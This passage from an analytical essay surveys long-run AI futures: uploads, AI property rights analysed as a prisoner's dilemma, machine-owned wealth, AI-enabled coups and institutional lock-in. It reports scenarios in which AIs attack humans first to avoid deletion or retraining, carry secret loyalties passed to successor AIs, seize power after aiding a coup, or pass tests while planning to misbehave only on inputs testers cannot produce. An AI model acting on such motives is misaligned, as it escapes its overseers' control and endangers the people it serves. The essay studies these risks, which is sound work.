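That last claim depends on uploads being conscious. People who think they would be usually argue that consciousness comes from what the brain does, so anything that does the same will be conscious. John Searle objected that a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. But a computer model of a calculator really does add, and nobody has shown whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition.

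Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system's physical parts affect one another. It implies that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it ran a perfect emulation of a brain, because its circuits are not connected the way a brain's parts are.

An upload would insist that it was conscious, as its original did. This would be better evidence of consciousness than the same claim from a language model, which learned it from human writing. An accurate upload would make the claim for the same internal reasons as a human, except any that depend on living tissue.

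Claims that simpler copies are conscious already go beyond the evidence. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, said the company's virtual fly was conscious in a limited way, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious. The fly model is too crude to support Andregg's claim, but the same claim about a more accurate model would be harder to dismiss, and there is still no accepted test for consciousness.

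### Who owns an upload

An upload is also a file, which someone must store and a computer must run. If the law treats it as property, whoever holds the file can copy or delete the person in it, or make her work. A thief could do the same in secret, and the person would have no way to leave.

Treating uploads as persons solves that problem but creates others. If a thousand copies of the violinist wake up, each remembers buying her house. The law could split her property among them, or require her to decide before the scan who would own it. Voting rights are harder to settle. Giving each copy a vote would let a politician who doubled his copies every month outvote a country within three years, but allowing only one vote per original human would force a thousand copies who had lived separate lives for decades to share one. Uploads also need not age, so an upload who ruled might never have to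 hand over power.

Lawmakers or courts would have to decide when deletion counts as killing. Deleting a copy ten minutes after it split from the others loses ten minutes of experience, while deleting it after ten years loses much more. Hanson expects uploads to make short-lived copies of themselves for single tasks. Each copy might agree beforehand to be deleted and still change its mind when the time came.

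### Which comes first

If uploads came first, designed AI might soon follow. A company with one uploaded AI researcher could run a thousand copies at a hundred times human speed, which would give it 100,000 years of thinking in a year. Experiments would slow the work. What scientists learned from scanning brains might also help them build AI on similar principles, perhaps before anyone had finished an upload.

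People working on safety could use the same speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong post, considers whether emulations could multiply trusted human thinking during the critical period. The emulations would at least begin with human values, but it is less certain that a person would stay trustworthy after becoming a thousand fast copies with more power than any human has held.

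A ban on superintelligence would leave more time to develop uploading first, but uploads would have to run in monitored facilities. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a level 4 upload running at human speed would need roughly a thousand H100 chips for its calculations and about a hundred thousand to hold it in the chips' own memory. Either number is far more than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have to distinguish an uploaded mind from a forbidden AI, and could end the upload's life by switching off the chips.

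Designed AI is currently well ahead of brain emulation, and it already does much of the tracing in connectome projects. Schons took up brain emulation mainly hoping to reduce the dangers of AI, but is now less certain that it would help because AI is advancing so quickly.

A superintelligence that wanted to help people could probably solve many of the remaining problems of scanning and modelling. By then, uploads would have little economic use. If a designed AI did an accountant's work for $10 a year, the wage would fall to about $10, and an upload that cost $1,000 a year to run could not cover its costs by working. It would have to live on savings or on the generosity of whoever was in charge, like any unmodified human. People might still upload to avoid death or to think faster, but uploading would not by itself give them any say over the machines.

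People who were uploaded would also have to trust the machine that copied them. An AI that had read all of a violinist's letters could produce a program that convinced her children it was her, without copying her brain. To rule that out, scientists would need to record activity in her living brain before the scan and compare it with activity inside the upload, using instruments and software the AI had not built.

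## Mixed outcomes between human and machine rule

In a mixed outcome, humans or their descendants live alongside machine minds, or people use AI but it stays limited. Many people hope for some of these outcomes, such as a peaceful economy of humans, uploads and AIs, but few would want others, such as a comfortable life as a machine's pet. Mixed outcomes differ mainly in what stops the stronger side from taking everything.

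### What could hold a mixed outcome together

Under shared property law, humans and AIs would own things, sign contracts and take their disputes to the same courts. AIs might respect human property because they wanted the law to protect their own property from other AIs. This would give humans some protection, but AIs could still respect one another's property and deny the same right to humans, just as European settlers in North America enforced one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

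A guardian AI would be strong enough to rule but would use its power for only a few purposes. In Tegmark's Gatekeeper scenario, as Conn summarises it, people have plenty of robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technological progress has stalled for ever. His Protector God does more to make people happy, though only in ways that leave them feeling in control. Nobody could force either machine to use its power sparingly, so its restraint would depend on its goals, which are hard to specify. A guardian built to prevent rival superintelligences with as little interference as possible might still watch every laboratory to do so.

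An AI might also keep people alive without giving them any say. They would be safe as long as the AI valued them and keeping them took few of its resources. An AI that wanted people to flourish might give them long and interesting lives. One that only wanted to preserve the species could keep just a few thousand people, much as zoos keep rare animals.

If humans confined a superintelligent AI and made it work for them, they would have to rely on their own safeguards. But people benefit from such an AI only by acting on what it produces. If a confined AI designs a vaccine, it affects the world as soon as a factory makes the vaccine, and people who can't fully check the design have to trust it. Someone also has to choose what the AI works on, which gives that person great power over everyone else.

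Humans and AIs could live apart, for instance if humans kept Earth and AIs took the rest of the solar system. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so the AIs would give up very little by leaving it alone. Distance would reduce everyday quarrels, but it would also make it harder to check whether each side was keeping its promises. If the AIs changed their minds, humans could do little to stop them, because the AIs would have a billion times as much energy.

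All these arrangements assume that machines become extremely capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will instead transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. Borretti imagines a similar world, in which AI remains much better at some tasks than others and most workers become managers of some kind. Workers lose some bargaining power to the owners of capital, but most people do fine.

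The slow spread of AI among US firms fits this picture better than AI's fast-growing role in AI research does. Takahashi gives another reason to doubt it. He expects people to keep making machines more autonomous as long as the cost is reasonable, because a machine is more useful the longer it can work without instructions.

### Legal rights for AI

Property law might help prevent a war between humans and AIs as well as divide wealth. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would be safer if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their argument appeals to self-interest and does not require AIs to be conscious. It concerns AIs whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is "moderate", meaning they might defeat humanity but would run a real risk in trying.

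Under current law an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it. An AI that wants to pursue its own goals therefore has a reason to attack first, and humans who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as one. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units.

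| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AIs do better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

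An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans would then still exploit AIs but treat them a little better, so that AIs that obeyed would get 1,500 and humans 3,500. AIs would rather obey, because fighting would get them only 1,000, and humans would rather exploit AIs, because leaving them alone would get humans only 3,000.

This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone, so no division would satisfy both. Humans also lose whatever AIs gain from the right, so AIs would have reason to expect humans to take it back.

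Contracts are different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and if one side failed to deliver, the other could sue. Each exchange in the model is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading indefinitely, while a decisive war can happen only once. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.

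| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trading is now an equilibrium, because neither side gains by attacking a partner that will keep trading. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant these rights before AIs are strong enough to fight, as evidence that humans intend to cooperate.

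### How much trust and patience peace needs

Salib and Goldstein's payoffs imply that the two sides need a lot of trust unless the gains from trade are large. Suppose trade would eventually bring each side 6,000. An AI that thinks humans are as likely to attack as to trade expects 3,000 from either trading or attacking, so it would attack if it thought a human attack was any more likely. If trade would bring only 5,001, even a 0.1% chance of a human attack makes striking first the better choice. If trade would bring 10,000, the AI should keep trading unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 83%.

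Both sides also need patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving future gains less weight than present ones) and suggest that including it would generally only require more exchanges. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each before discounting adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is better. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the loss per exchange is below 0.06%. Partners could easily meet that condition if they trade every minute, but probably not if they trade once a year.

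The model also fixes the prize for an attack at 5,000, no matter how long the two sides have traded. In reality, trade would make each side richer and therefore a more tempting target.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. But those groups depended on each other and could hurt each other. And the European powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

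### Where the case fails for stronger AI

In Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs have reason to keep the peace because war destroys resources and trade is useful. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

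The terms of peace get worse for humans as AI gets stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs have a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of resources. Fighting would then get them about 98% of the original resources on average, so they would accept peace only if humans kept less than 2%. A very strong AI might therefore keep the peace while leaving people almost nothing. An AI that could win without losses or risk would not need to leave them even that.

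Salib and Goldstein's case for continued trade between humans and AIs relies on comparative advantage, which means that someone can be worth hiring even if the employer is better at the job. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in earnings, so she gains by paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long. An AI short of computer chips might similarly hire people to maintain its machines and save its chips for more valuable work.

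This works only if humans do not use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of energy would do better to take the energy people need to live, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a wage anyone can live on. If an AI could do a year's maintenance with $100 worth of chip time, it would not pay a person more than $100 to do it.

Rights could help AIs become that strong. An AI could spend its earnings on computers, weapons and political influence until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. These would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and would require them to disclose how they used computing power. AIs would also have no right to copy themselves freely. Humans could also deter AIs from war by preparing to cripple the production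 of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people.

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would at worst delay a war that was coming anyway. They concede that the delayed war could be worse, because humans would have had some chance against the earlier, weaker AI. Their conclusion that rights would probably reduce the overall danger depends heavily on war being almost certain without rights. That near-certainty follows from the payoffs they chose, and they acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If humans and AIs would otherwise have left each other alone, rights might add to the danger.

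### When machines own most of the wealth

Even peaceful trade could move most wealth to machines. In an invented example, humans start with 90% of all wealth and machines with 10%. Human wealth grows by 2% a year and machine wealth by 7%, both compounding continuously.

| Year | Human-owned wealth | Machine-owned wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 44 | About 220 | About 220 | 50% |
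| 88 | About 520 | About 4,700 | 10% |

Humans begin with nine times as much wealth as the machines. If the machines' wealth grows faster by five percentage points a year, they catch up when e^(0.05t) = 9, which gives t = ln 9 ÷ 0.05, or about 44 years. After another 44 years, the machines have nine times as much as the humans. These dates depend only on the difference between the two growth rates, so human wealth could rise quickly, rise slowly or fall in the meantime.

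In this example, human wealth grows almost sixfold over the 88 years. If the population stayed about the same size and people shared the gains reasonably fairly, most of them would live much better. But anyone funding a political campaign, fighting a lawsuit or buying land would face owners with nine times as much money. Land could become unaffordable for many people even as food and medicine became cheap.

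Human welfare can rise while human influence falls. A society that banned advanced AI might instead keep full control of its affairs but stay poorer and sicker than it needed to be.

A yearly tax on machine-owned wealth, paid to humans, could keep the human and machine shares of wealth constant. With these growth rates, the required rate is five percentage points multiplied by the human share. Humans would need a tax of 4.5% to keep 90% of the wealth, 2.5% to keep half and 0.5% to keep a tenth. If they waited until they held only a tenth, they would need a lower rate but would have to impose it on machines that owned the other nine-tenths.

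### Rule by a few people through AI

The machines in that example own their wealth. If a few people owned the machines instead, humans would still rule, but most people might have no more influence than if the machines ruled.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country and then rule it without much help. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI loyal to the ruler could do all their jobs, strikes and mutinies would have little effect. The ruler could eventually replace the supporters who helped carry out the coup.

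A head of state might start by insisting that military robots follow presidential orders even when those orders break the law. A company's chief executive could instead give AIs a secret loyalty and have them pass it on to later generations, until some of those AIs controlled military robots. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to design weapons, break into computer systems or plan a conventional coup. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

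The research organisation Epoch estimates that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Not all of them would be useful for seizing power, but even a million experts working secretly for one person would give that person an enormous advantage.

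The argument depends on AI far beyond today's, surpassing top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and on robots completely replacing soldiers and manual workers. A ruler with such AI but few robots would still need people to run power stations and repair tanks, and those people could resist.

Other companies, governments and branches of the armed forces would also have AI, which they could use to uncover a plot. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead, but they think it is serious even when several are close. Rivals offer less protection against a president who already commands the army than against a company that would have to defeat the army.

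Plotters would also have to trust their AI. A misaligned AI might help with a coup and then take power for itself, which could deter a careful plotter but perhaps not a reckless one. An AI trained to obey the law might refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of training, along with independent checks for secret loyalties. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Their argument is mainly about how AI could make a coup easier, not how likely one is, because they make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

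### How much the outcomes differ in value

A tyranny would clearly be worse than peaceful coexistence, but it is less clear how much better a future could be. MacAskill (2025) argues in the essay series *Better Futures* that even a future that seems wonderful could fall far short of what is possible. He develops the point with Fin Moorhouse in one of the essays, "No Easy Eutopia".

MacAskill and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly great future has at least 50%. They contrast these with a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of the things people now want. They think the improvement from today's world to that utopia might be tiny compared with the improvement from there to the best futures.

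The value of a future may depend on several factors multiplied together. If there were five factors, a society that did 70% as well as possible on each would achieve only 17% of the possible value (0.7⁵). A society can also make a terrible moral mistake without noticing. If AIs were conscious and suffered, a world that confined billions of them to serve contented humans might seem like a paradise to the humans but be a catastrophe. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. With a weight of 10, a future with a tenth as much suffering as happiness would have no net value.

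MacAskill compares the value of preventing a catastrophe with the value of improving the future if humanity avoids one. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but the future would then be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best future's value, because it would give a further 20% chance of a future worth 10%. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72%, because it would raise the future's value by 90 percentage points in 80% of cases. He acknowledges that improving the long-run future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe, and regards this as the strongest argument against his view.

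The 10% figure depends on a contested theory of value. Suppose a common-sense utopia fills one solar system, while the best future fills a billion solar systems with equally good lives. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, the utopia has a billionth of the best future's value. If extra lives add less and less value, it might have more than 90%. Someone who cares mainly that existing people live well and govern themselves might also consider the utopia close to ideal.

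MacAskill replies that his approach does not require people to accept that only consequences matter or that there are objective facts about value. Someone who doubts that such facts exist can ask what she would want after careful reflection. That makes the question meaningful for more people, but two people could reflect carefully and still disagree about whether a larger population makes the future better. The percentages also make sense only if one can measure very different futures on a single scale.

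Theories of value also disagree about these arrangements. A guardian that secretly managed everyone's life could be very good if happiness is what matters, but bad if people ought to govern themselves. Confining AI to human service might be harmless if AIs feel nothing, but terrible if they suffer. Most theories would agree that a cruel dictatorship or a zoo full of miserable people was a bad outcome, so avoiding the worst mixed outcomes is much less controversial than ranking the good ones.

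MacAskill thinks we know too little about the best futures to aim at a particular one. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. He suggests that such a society would have a very low risk of catastrophe, make decisions thoughtfully, leave room for many moral views and keep many possible futures open. Coexistence under shared law could meet that description if humans and AIs were both secure. A guardian that had permanently stopped technological progress would have closed off many of the options that viatopia is meant to preserve.

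## What makes an outcome permanent

A guardian AI, a ban or a peace between humans and machines shapes the distant future only if it lasts. Bostrom argues that it would be hard for civilisation to keep rising and collapsing for ever without dying out or turning into something new. The cause of the collapses would have to strike every advanced civilisation, or one would eventually escape the cycle. It would also have to be something that no civilisation could learn to prevent but that was too weak to kill everyone. Only a finely balanced mechanism, rather like a thermostat, could meet all these conditions.

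Without such a mechanism, the pattern eventually ends, just as a ban on AI does if its yearly chance of a breach stays the same. The pattern can last forever only if the chance that a cycle ends in extinction or a breakthrough falls towards zero fast enough. If that chance is 10% in the first cycle and halves each time, the pattern has about an 81% chance of never ending. If it falls more slowly, to 5% in the second cycle, 3.3% in the third, 2.5% in the fourth and so on, the pattern will certainly end, although it has a 47% chance of lasting through the first thousand cycles.

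Bostrom thinks a plateau could last somewhat longer than a cycle, because a stable government with strong surveillance powers might prevent change. Extinction is permanent without anything to maintain it. A posthuman civilisation could fall back to a human level, but he suggests the yearly chance of this might decline once it had survived the most dangerous inventions and settled other planets.

### Lock-in

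*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) counts a feature of the long-run future as locked in if it was once notably uncertain and far fewer serious possibilities now remain. The uncertainty is that of an observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, so a feature does not become locked in merely because somebody learns more about it. Human extinction is one example. Another is many independent groups leaving for space in different directions, if this leaves them permanently unable to coordinate.

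The philosopher Toby Ord used the term "lock-in" for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This definition would exclude a dictator who could give up power at any time but never will. Finnveden and colleagues' definition includes the dictator, but they acknowledge that it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

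Some researchers worry most about value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Even then, laws, languages and rulers could keep changing for a million years.

### How an institution could keep its goals

Finnveden and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about whether any institution will do so.

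To make an outcome permanent, an institution would first have to store its goal. A text preserves only part of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. A stored AI or uploaded mind could answer such questions, and computers can copy it exactly. Suppose each copy of a given bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, and at the end of the year a computer restores every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the majority value is wrong about three times in a million. With five, it is wrong about once in a hundred million, and each further pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly 300-fold. Error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability with less storage.

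Error correction works only if the errors are independent, and a meteorite that destroys a computer damages all its bits at once. The institution would therefore keep copies of its data in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Learning is harder to guard against. An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and what it learns might change its goals. Error correction does not help, because the computer is still working properly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping an unaltered copy of the original AI and starting it afresh for each hard case. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders, and the institution would distrust any verdict that depended on the order. Copies that had learned less would supervise those doing research and approve each new design. AIs doing routine work would often return to a state that others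 had already tested. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) compares this arrangement to letting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton interpret the US Constitution.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI could pass every test while planning to misbehave only when it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a particular huge number. They suggest supervising the AI closely whenever such an input appears, or reading its intentions from its internal computations. Voting among copies of one mind also has a weakness, because the copies are not independent judges, and a bad argument that fooled one would probably fool the others.

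An institution that feared changes to its goals enough could refuse to hear new arguments, or stop philosophy and technology altogether, which would make its goals much easier to keep. But a civilisation that stopped developing technology before it could leave Earth would die when the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable, in one or two billion years.

The institution also has to survive rebellion. Loyal AIs would protect it from strikes and mutinies, as they would protect the leader of an AI-enabled coup, and they could also watch anyone who might attack it. In 2022, renting eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably do at least as much computing as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world produces today. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost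 would be less than 1% of world output. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take 12 to 39 years, though current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be needed. A dominant institution would mainly need to stop others from acquiring weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, and stop them from leaving for parts of space it did not control. They are less sure about computer security, because one successful hack might do more damage in a very centralised world. Citizens might still be able to vote if the institution's goal was to protect democracy.

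In "AGI and Lock-In", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less certain that people can align AGI and prevent its goals from drifting. They are most confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating. They put the chance that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more, and above 50% if one sets aside rival civilisations. If alignment fails, they think misaligned machines would probably rule, rather than human politics continuing as before.

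### Undying rulers and designed heirs

MacAskill adds several ways in which the present could have a lasting influence on the future. One is that rulers might stop dying. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

There is some evidence that ageing alone does little to limit how long dictators rule. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. But the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power for other reasons before they die of old age, and a longer life would matter most to a dictator who had already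 removed those other threats.

Even rulers who die could choose what their successors believe. According to MacAskill, most minds made after AGI will probably be designed, and their designers will decide what those minds want. A dictatorship might then need no secret police, because it could design citizens who sincerely approve of it. If moral progress depends partly on young people rejecting their parents' views, even a well-meaning democracy could end that progress by designing children who agree with everyone else.

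People might also edit their own minds. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. Someone who also wants to keep such a preference would resist later changes to it. MacAskill worries about such people if they also hold power for a very long time.

Technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology it ever could, would remove another source of change. No new weapon or communication technology could then upset the existing order. If defence were also much easier than attack, several powers could keep what they had indefinitely, even without a singleton. The first division of distant star systems might then be permanent.

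No ruler would need all of this at the start. A government might secure itself for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government's chance of losing power started at 10% and halved at each stage, it would probably never fall. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution may already have begun such a process. For that, the United States would have to win the race to superintelligence and build AI-enforced institutions on the framers' liberal ideas.

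He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, and most of that reduction to come from causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. This personal judgement assumes that AGI is likely to arrive soon and speed up technological progress enormously.

### Whether history will stop changing

Nearly every political order has ended, which is a reason to expect that future ones will too. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The ball settles because friction slows it, so the comparison supports his reply only if something will slow historical change. The mechanisms he proposes all depend on technologies that don't exist yet. They are a reason to think the future could differ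 from the past, but the historical record is still evidence against the claim that it certainly will.

Hanson, the economist who described a world of uploads, doubts that immortality would bring stable values or a single ruler. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to an earlier book by MacAskill, he notes that firms, clubs and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but it changes and "consistently rots". Immortals can also compete, as bacteria do. Hanson thinks the argument depends on one AI improving so suddenly that it overpowers everyone else, which he finds unlikely.

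His examples are weaker against Finnveden and colleagues' mechanism than against immortality alone, because no firm can bring back its founder, unchanged, to check whether the current managers have strayed. The mechanism also doesn't require a sudden leap by one AI, since most of the world's powers could set up the institution by agreement. So far, though, they have not managed to agree on much smaller things.

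In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls about for long enough may fall in, and it then stays there until something knocks it out. But Tomasik leans towards thinking that stable goals are hard to reach. An advanced civilisation might be a society of many interacting AIs, with no single place where its values are written down. Its members' goals would also be easier to edit than human ones, so values could drift faster than they do now until somebody stopped the drift.

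Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's warning about an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving each change safe. Even if each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the AI would have a 37% chance of keeping them intact through all the changes. Checks by older copies of the AI would help if those copies could still understand the newer versions.

Tomasik also thinks that values may drift a long way before anyone makes them permanent, in which case the values that last for billions of years would seem alien to us. He says it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that survived were those of this century's humans, out of all the creatures that have lived on Earth.

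Competition could change a civilisation even if none of its members changed their minds, because some would gain influence faster than others. Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, gives farming as a precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although almost nobody would have chosen this. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future that arises this way "evolutionary".

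He identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or an advantage for defenders large enough to let each community ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 70% chance of no such defensive advantage if both are absent. An evolutionary future then has a probability of at least 21%.

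In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) also accepts that competition between societies could prevent lock-in. He had earlier argued that digital people might make a society stable for billions of years, but in this post he calls that discussion "pretty hand-wavy".

Competition could end in lock-in if technology stopped changing and one way of life remained the fittest. Hanson expects convergence to come much sooner, however, if people create central powers to hold competition back. MacAskill wants enough regulation to keep many values alive while people reflect, and admits that this means locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson objects that a body strong enough to do this could itself freeze everyone's values. MacAskill can reply that leaving everything to the strongest competitor is dangerous, but Hanson is right that the regulator needs limits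 too.

### A model of the paths

A simple probability model shows how temporary arrangements can lead to permanent ones. A civilisation starts undecided, and may move to refusal or to a mixed outcome. Machine rule, lasting rule by humans or their posthuman descendants, and extinction without a successor are the three absorbing states, which a civilisation never leaves. Each row of the table gives a civilisation's chances of being in each state a decade later, given its current state. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

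| State now | Undecided | Refusal | Mixed | Machine rule | Human rule | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A mixed outcome has equal chances of turning into machine rule and human rule, so it ends in machine rule half the time. Let u be the chance that an undecided civilisation ends in machine rule, and r the chance for one that is refusing. Then

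u = 0.40u + 0.10r + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10

r = 0.75r + 0.20u.

The second equation gives r = 0.8u. Putting that into the first gives 0.52u = 0.25, so u is about 48%. The same method gives about 41% for human rule and 11% for extinction. On average, a civilisation reaches one of these three permanent outcomes after about 56 years, but about 14% are still in a temporary state after a century.

Two variations each change one assumption. In the first, the chance that refusal lapses in a given decade falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the chance that refusal continues rises to 0.85. In the second, a mixed outcome ends as often as before but tends to end better, with a 0.05 chance of machine rule and a 0.15 chance of human rule.

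| Case | Machine rule | Human rule | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| Refusal lapses half as often | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Mixed outcomes end better | 34% | 55% | 11% |

More durable refusal makes little difference overall, partly because only one civilisation in six ever tries refusal. For a civilisation that starts in refusal, halving the chance of a lapse lowers the chance of machine rule from 38% to 31%. Improving the exits from mixed outcomes instead lowers it to 27%. The gap between the two changes is much smaller for these civilisations than across all civilisations.

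Even that benefit of a longer refusal comes from what a civilisation can do during it. Each extra decade gives it another 3% chance of reaching lasting human rule, perhaps through enhancement, and another 2% chance of dying out. If a refusal could only lapse, its length would not affect the final percentages, and the chance of machine rule would be 50% whether the civilisation had waited ten years or ten thousand. People would still have lived their lives during the wait, which is a good reason to want one. But in this model, delay affects the long-run outcome mainly through what it changes afterwards. A ban could improve the later odds if researchers used it to solve alignment, but not if it ended with the same rivals knowing no more than before.

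### What constant chances leave out

The model's biggest omission is any change in probabilities over time. A refusal three centuries old is as likely to lapse as one that began last decade, and however long rulers hold power, they never become too entrenched to remove.

The longer a mixed outcome lasted, the more wealth and influence machines might gain. Suppose the chance of machine rule starts at 0.10 per decade and rises by 0.01 each decade until it reaches 0.20, while the chance of human rule falls from 0.10 to zero. An undecided civilisation then has a 58% chance of ending in machine rule instead of 48%. If people learned to govern machines better over the same period, the odds would shift towards human rule.

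The model also puts very different futures in the same category. Machine rule includes both a massacre and a willing succession, and human rule includes both a democracy and an immortal tyrant. In the model, a mixed outcome cannot collapse into extinction or return to the undecided state, though a real one might do either.

The permanence of the end states is also an assumption. Suppose machine rule and human rule each had a 0.1% chance per decade of breaking down into the undecided state. Either would last 10,000 years on average, which most people would call permanent. But each breakdown would bring another 11% chance of extinction, the only state that would still be permanent. On average, the civilisation would die out after about 80,000 years. To last for millions of years, it would need a much smaller chance of breakdown, or one that kept falling.

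## The paths of other civilisations

If many civilisations have learned to build artificial minds, some of them probably did so millions or billions of years ago, and what became of them might be visible from Earth. For over sixty years, astronomers have searched for radio signals, laser pulses, waste heat and other signs of alien technology, but they have found nothing convincing.

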